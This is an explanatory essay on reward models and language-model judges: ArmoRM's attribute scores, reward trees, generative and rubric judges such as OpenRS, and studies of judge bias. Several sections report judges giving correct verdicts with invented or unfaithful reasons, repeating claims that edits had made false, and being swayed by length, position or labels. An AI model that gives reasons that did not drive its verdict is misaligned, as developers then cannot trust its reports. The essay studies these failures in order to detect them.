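Testing a reward model measures how it scores particular responses, but the policy will write responses that nobody has tested. An explanation of the model's scores helps a developer predict how it will score those. In the example of 100 pairs, rewarding length and rewarding correctness gave the same accuracy, but a developer who knew which one the model rewarded could predict what a policy would learn from it.

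The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' study show how an explanation could help. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the reward models' accuracy on that data gave little reason to suspect a problem with lists. If an explanation had suggested that the models add points for lists, a developer could have reformatted a few hundred responses as lists, rescored them and found the problem before training a policy.

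The explanation would still have needed that test, because about half of the mechanisms proposed by He and colleagues' trained explainer failed when tested. But ruling out a wrong explanation only takes editing and rescoring a few responses, whereas missing one of the reward model's preferences can waste a whole training run.

How much a developer needs explanations depends on how the reward model will be used. Benchmark accuracy is a reasonable basis for trust when the reward model is choosing the best of 16 responses from a familiar language model. It is not enough for a long reinforcement learning run, because the responses being scored will keep changing as the policy learns. People can check samples of the new responses during training, but they are more likely to notice a growing habit if they know what to look for.

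## Reward models built to give reasons

Developers can build reward models that give reasons with their scores, rather than explaining the scores afterwards. Some of these models split the score into named parts, such as correctness and helpfulness. Others write an assessment of a response before scoring it. Either way, a developer can read a reason for each score but still has to find out whether the score actually depended on it.

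### A score made of named parts

ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, predicts 19 ratings and combines them into one score. Wang and colleagues built it on a Llama-3 8B network that other researchers had trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. They kept that network fixed and added a layer with 19 outputs, which they trained by regression on ratings from eight datasets. The ratings covered attributes such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and the readability of code.

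ArmoRM weights its attributes differently for each prompt, because safety matters more for a question about explosives than for an algebra problem. A small gating network takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The team trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

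Most of the ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity. To correct for this, the team subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each predicted rating:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

Each λᵢ is set so that the corrected rating r′ᵢ is uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference set of responses. The final score is Σ gᵢ · r′ᵢ, where gᵢ is the gating network's weight for attribute i.

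Suppose a simpler version of this model, with two attributes besides verbosity, scores two answers about a tax form:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, predicted | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second answer, predicted | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| λ | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| First answer, corrected | 0.60 | 0.65 | |
| Second answer, corrected | 0.60 | 0.45 | |
| Weight for this prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | |

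The first answer scores 0.635 and the second 0.495. The first answer's advantage in helpfulness was no larger than its extra length would predict, so the correction removes it. The remaining gap of 0.14 comes entirely from correctness.

The correction removes the link with verbosity only on average. When a longer answer really is more helpful, the correction lowers a score that the answer deserved, which could lead to the kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models.

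Splitting the score didn't reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model built on Llama-3 8B and 89.3 for an Nvidia model with 340 billion parameters.

### What the names guarantee

For any one prompt, ArmoRM's weights are fixed, and each corrected rating is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h. The total is therefore also a weighted sum, w · h, as in an ordinary scalar reward model. The design divides this last step into named parts but does not explain how the model computes h.

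Each output is named after the ratings it was trained to predict, and the name doesn't guarantee that it measures only that quality. ArmoRM has two helpfulness outputs because it learned from two datasets with different rating instructions. About 200 people in the United States rated one, and GPT-4 rated the other. If raters tended to give confident answers higher marks for correctness, the correctness output would reward confidence too.

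The attributes also overlap. Correct answers tend to be helpful and clear, so the helpfulness output could predict helpfulness ratings fairly well by detecting correctness. Ordinary preference pairs are a poor test of whether an output measures its own attribute, because the better response is usually better in several ways. They can also make an accurate output look useless, since even a perfect measure of verbosity won't predict people's choices if they chose for other reasons.

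A fairer test would use pairs of responses that people rated differently on one attribute and about the same on the rest. Researchers could select such pairs using HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. If the safety output predicted which response was more helpful as accurately as the helpfulness output did, a developer shouldn't assume that either output measures the attribute it is named after.

### Reward trees

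An earlier design, the reward tree, makes every step readable. It consists of yes-or-no questions about a situation, and the answers lead to a branch with a fixed reward. Bewley and colleagues, and separately Kalra and Brown, learned such trees from preferences between the behaviors of agents in simulated tasks. A tree for landing an aircraft might check whether the aircraft is close to the runway, then whether its wings are level, and a reader can follow these checks to see why a landing earned its reward.

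These trees work best when a task comes with measurements, such as distance and angle. Text doesn't come with measurements like these. A tree could easily check whether a tax answer has more than 200 words, but it would need something like a language model to check whether the deadline is correct, and that model's reasons would be as hard to find as before. SARM's weighted sum of features has a similar limit, since it doesn't explain why a feature was active.

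### Writing an assessment first

Generative reward models write critiques of responses. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses the term "semi-scalar" for models that produce both a critique and a number. CLoud, an early semi-scalar model from 2024, keeps the language model's output layer and adds a reward head. The model writes a critique of a response, and the reward head then computes a score from the hidden state at the end of the critique. The developers first trained CLoud to imitate critiques from a larger model. They then had it write its own critiques and trained the reward head on those, using preference pairs.

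The critique can affect CLoud's score because the final hidden state depends on it. But that hidden state also depends directly on the response, so the reward head could learn to score the response without using the critique.

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, both from 2025, have no reward head and write their verdicts as text. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles that suit the prompt, critiques the responses and scores each one. Its developers sampled many assessments, discarded the ones whose scores favored the wrong response, and trained the model on a selection of the rest. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ranking responses correctly. Developers can also sample several assessments of the same responses and add up each response's scores.

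RM-R1 first learns to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, then trains with reinforcement learning. Before comparing responses, it writes a rubric for a chat prompt or its own solution to a math or coding problem.

In both cases, reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct verdict regardless of the quality of its reasons. A model that correctly picks the better response gets the same reward whether the error it cites in the worse one is real or invented.

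### Rewards from a written rubric

In the Open Rubric System, or OpenRS, Jia and colleagues give an unmodified language model a meta-rubric, which is a set of written principles for making rubrics. The model then acts as a judge and compares two responses in four steps:

1. The judge lists the important differences between them.
2. It writes criteria that address those differences and gives each a weight.
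3. It compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better).
4. Ordinary code calculates the weighted average, s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ is a criterion's weight and vₖ is the judge's verdict on it.

Suppose the judge compares two tax answers. It gives the correct deadline a weight of 3 and a verdict of 2, clarity a weight of 2 and a verdict of 0, and brevity a weight of 1 and a verdict of −1. The first answer wins with a score of 5/6, or 0.83. If both answers had given the correct deadline, the score would have been −0.17 and the second would have won, so the deadline decided the result.

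Separate programs check requirements such as word limits and add or subtract a fixed amount. To save time during training, OpenRS compares each response in a group with one randomly chosen member. A group of eight then needs 7 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

The wording of the principles matters a lot. Jia and colleagues trained a language model to propose edits to the meta-rubric and kept the versions that best matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs. This raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7. Skipping the list of differences lowered it to 88.9. Developers can change the reward directly by editing these principles, whereas ARGO's rubrics only approximate another model's scores.

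Code calculates the final score from the judge's verdicts, so those verdicts do cause the score. But Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may form an implicit preference when it sees both responses, and could then write criteria and choose weights that favor the one it prefers.

### Accuracy and cost

The table shows results that Jia and colleagues report for scalar models and for judges that write reasons. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small differences in content despite differences in style. JudgeBench has hard questions about knowledge and reasoning. The Chinese set contains people's preferences across more than 40 kinds of request.

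| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preferences | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Scalar, named parts | 66.5 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Written | – | 72.2 | – | – |
| RM-R1, 32B | Written | – | 75.3 | 83.9 | – |
| OpenRS, Qwen 8B | Rubric | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
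| OpenRS, Qwen 235B | Rubric | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |

The OpenRS judge built on Qwen 235B scored highest of the models in the table on all four tests, but the Llama-based Skywork model, a scalar model with a small fraction of the parameters, came within 0.2 points of it on RM-Bench. The Skywork model also beat RM-R1, which is four times its size, on both tests where RM-R1 has a result.

The two models built on Qwen 8B allow a fairer comparison of the methods. OpenRS led by 9.8 points on RM-Bench and 16.1 on JudgeBench, while the scalar model led by about 3 points on each of the other two benchmarks. Writing out reasons probably helps most when a judge can check an answer by working through it. The small OpenRS judge scored only 26.9 on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests how well answers follow precise instructions.

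The results on the Chinese set may somewhat favor judges. The team checked some of its human labels with several language-model judges and human reviewers and marked them as errors, so judges may not have been penalized for disagreeing with some of those labels.

A written assessment also takes much more computation. By the earlier rule of two operations per parameter for each token, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters needs about 10 trillion operations to read a 100-token prompt and a 500-token response. The large OpenRS judge, which uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, would need about 92 trillion to read the prompt and two such responses and write a 1,000-token assessment.

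When Jia and colleagues trained a large policy with OpenRS, the judge ran on 128 GPUs. Scoring took 45 percent of the time in each training step, and generating the responses took 33 percent.

The resulting policy averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 for one trained with a scalar reward model. Nearly three-quarters of that improvement came from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by 1 point. Training against a judge may therefore have improved the policy's judging more than its other abilities.

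### Right verdicts with poor reasons

A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason. To measure this, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the reasons human experts had written for their choices into separate points in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had 19 language models judge the same pairs of responses and list five reasons each. Another model then checked how many of the human points each list contained. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't count several times.

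Even the best models recovered only about 40 percent of the points humans made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered only about half as many points. In one case, a user asked for ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the right response. o3's explanation included the other response's failure to keep to the limit or name the product. o3-mini's explanation cited the winner's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check whether the ads were that short.

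Training a judge model only on verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of human reviewers' points that also appeared in its reasons fell from 25 to 21 percent, while the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Careful checking earned no extra reward when the judge could reach the same verdict from a simpler cue.

The team's alternative multiplies a score for the verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong) by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match the human experts' points come early in the list. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the reasons score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reasons score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

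Training on this combined reward raised the share of human points recovered to 37 percent and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. Verdicts also improved. The larger of two judges scored 82.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7 after training on verdicts alone. A policy trained with the improved judge scored 69.1 on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0 with the other judge.

*R-Align* also found that a judge's verdicts can improve without its reasons improving. With the paper's training method, a 14-billion-parameter judge gave both a correct verdict and sound reasoning in about 54 percent of HelpSteer3 cases, up from about 40 percent.

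These studies mostly measure how well a judge justifies its verdict, so a judge could list the same points as a human expert even if it chose the longer response because of its length. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Good reasons therefore don't always determine the verdict, even when the judge writes them first.

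### Changing the evidence

Another way to test a judge's reasons is to change the facts they describe. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) made small edits to one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point. A judge built on Llama 8B updated its assessment of that point only 64.5 percent of the time. In 34 percent of cases, it repeated a claim that the edit had made false.

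The researchers then trained the judge with a method called DeCert, which needs no human explanations. It scores an assessment on whether its claims are true, whether it covers the important differences, and whether its claims support the verdict. DeCert then multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root to get an overall score. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an average would give 0.63, so one serious failure lowers the overall score more than it would lower an average. When several assessments reach the same correct verdict, DeCert trains the judge to prefer the best-supported one over the worst.

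After this training, the Llama judge updated its assessment 88.9 percent of the time and repeated a false claim in 11.1 percent of cases. Its reasons now depended more on what the responses said. However, DeCert uses language models to do the checking, and they could miss the same errors as the judge. Sun and colleagues also caution that their tests don't show that the reasons reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

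### Biases that writing doesn't remove

A judge that compares two responses may favor one because of its position. Before DeCert training, the Llama judge picked the better response 63.9 percent of the time in the original order, but was right in both orders only 45.2 percent of the time. The most consistent trained judge, built on Qwen, still changed its verdict on nearly one pair in five when the responses were swapped. If a judge reverses itself this way and explains each verdict by the quality of the responses, at least one of its explanations leaves out something that affected the verdict.

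Published scores are also hard to compare because researchers handle the order of the two responses differently. GRAM-R², another generative reward model, scores 81.0 on JudgeBench in Wang and colleagues' table but 43.7 in Sun and colleagues' table, which counts a verdict only if it is correct in both orders. The stricter rule probably explains part of the gap.

Labels and length can sway written judgments too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judge models pairs of summaries with the same meaning but different wording. They labeled each summary as written by either a language model or older software. When they showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly changed this.

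Those criteria made length bias slightly worse. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition, judges that gave a direct verdict shifted toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Judges that used the criteria shifted by 9 to 14 points, perhaps because the longer summary seemed more complete.

The judge did better under a stricter procedure that required it to write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then score the summaries using only those notes. Padding shifted its verdicts by at most 2 points, and revealing the true labels changed 5 to 22 percent of them. But without labels, it called 82 to 94 percent of the pairs ties, so it had few preferences to shift. Ties were correct for these pairs, but the experiment doesn't show whether the procedure would still detect small, real differences.

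The effect of labels is also less clear than the reversals suggest. Judges that gave direct verdicts moved toward correct labels but hardly at all toward reversed ones, which label-following alone wouldn't explain. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries, used older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reported no confidence intervals.

A judge can also contain information about which response is better that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on pairs where the response that looked better was actually worse. They used the models' verdicts, not written explanations. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time, while a probe trained on the models' hidden states agreed 84.6 percent of the time.

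Some of the probe's success came from length, since always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9 percent. But the probe still scored 68.6 percent after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The hidden states therefore contained more than surface cues, even though the verdicts were worse than chance.

The probe had no advantage on two other tests, where judges scored one response at a time against a rubric. Scoring responses separately avoids position bias and may reduce the bias toward longer responses. However, it lowered OpenRS's average across the four benchmarks from 89.4 to 86.1, so developers may have to give up some accuracy.

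### Does the reason decide the verdict?

Researchers could test this more directly by changing a judge's written reasons before it gives its verdict. Suppose it has written that the first tax answer gives the wrong deadline. If changing "first" to "second" reverses the verdict, the reason mattered. If the verdict stays the same when all the reasons are deleted, the judge can reach it without them.

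The HelpSteer2-Preference models that named only the winner showed that some judges don't need written reasons. Written reasons may still have an effect when a judge produces them.

Even when a reason determines the verdict, it may not show what led the judge to write it. A judge might call an answer "thorough" because it is long, then choose the answer because of that description. A developer could test for this by cutting repetition from the answer while keeping its content, then asking for a new assessment. If the judge no longer calls the answer thorough, length was probably responsible.

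Written reasons therefore need the same editing tests as explanations of scalar scores. Their advantage is that they give a developer something specific to test. Some make claims that anyone can check, such as that an answer gives the wrong deadline or exceeds a word limit. Such a claim may reveal a real fault in the answer even if it didn't decide the verdict.

### The case for scalar models

Wu attributes the popularity of scalar rewards to their simplicity and compatibility with reinforcement learning. They also take much less compute to produce than written assessments. A scalar model usually scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect their scores.

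Scalar scores can also distinguish responses more finely. Some reinforcement learning methods compare several responses to the same prompt and learn nothing from the rewards if all the scores are the same. A judge that gives whole-number ratings may rate four decent answers 7 out of 10, while a scalar model will almost always give them different scores. Some of those small differences will be noise, but with enough training data others will reflect real preferences.

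Training on comparisons also ties a scalar model's scores to how often people choose one response over another. A general-purpose judge lacks this connection unless developers add it. The Qwen 8B version of Skywork-V2 learned from 26 million preference pairs, although language models helped label much of that data. A scalar model can also learn preferences that people can't put into words. If most people find one condolence letter warmer than another but can't say why, their choices can still teach the model, whereas a rubric contains only what someone has written down. For the same reason, a scalar model can learn shortcuts that nobody would have put in a rubric.

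Developers can use both types together. A scalar model could score every response while a slower judge evaluates a sample, including some of the highest-scoring responses. If a tax answer gets a high score but the judge's critique lists the deadline as an error, someone can look up the deadline. If the critique is right, the developer can change the date in other answers and see whether the scalar model's scores change at all.
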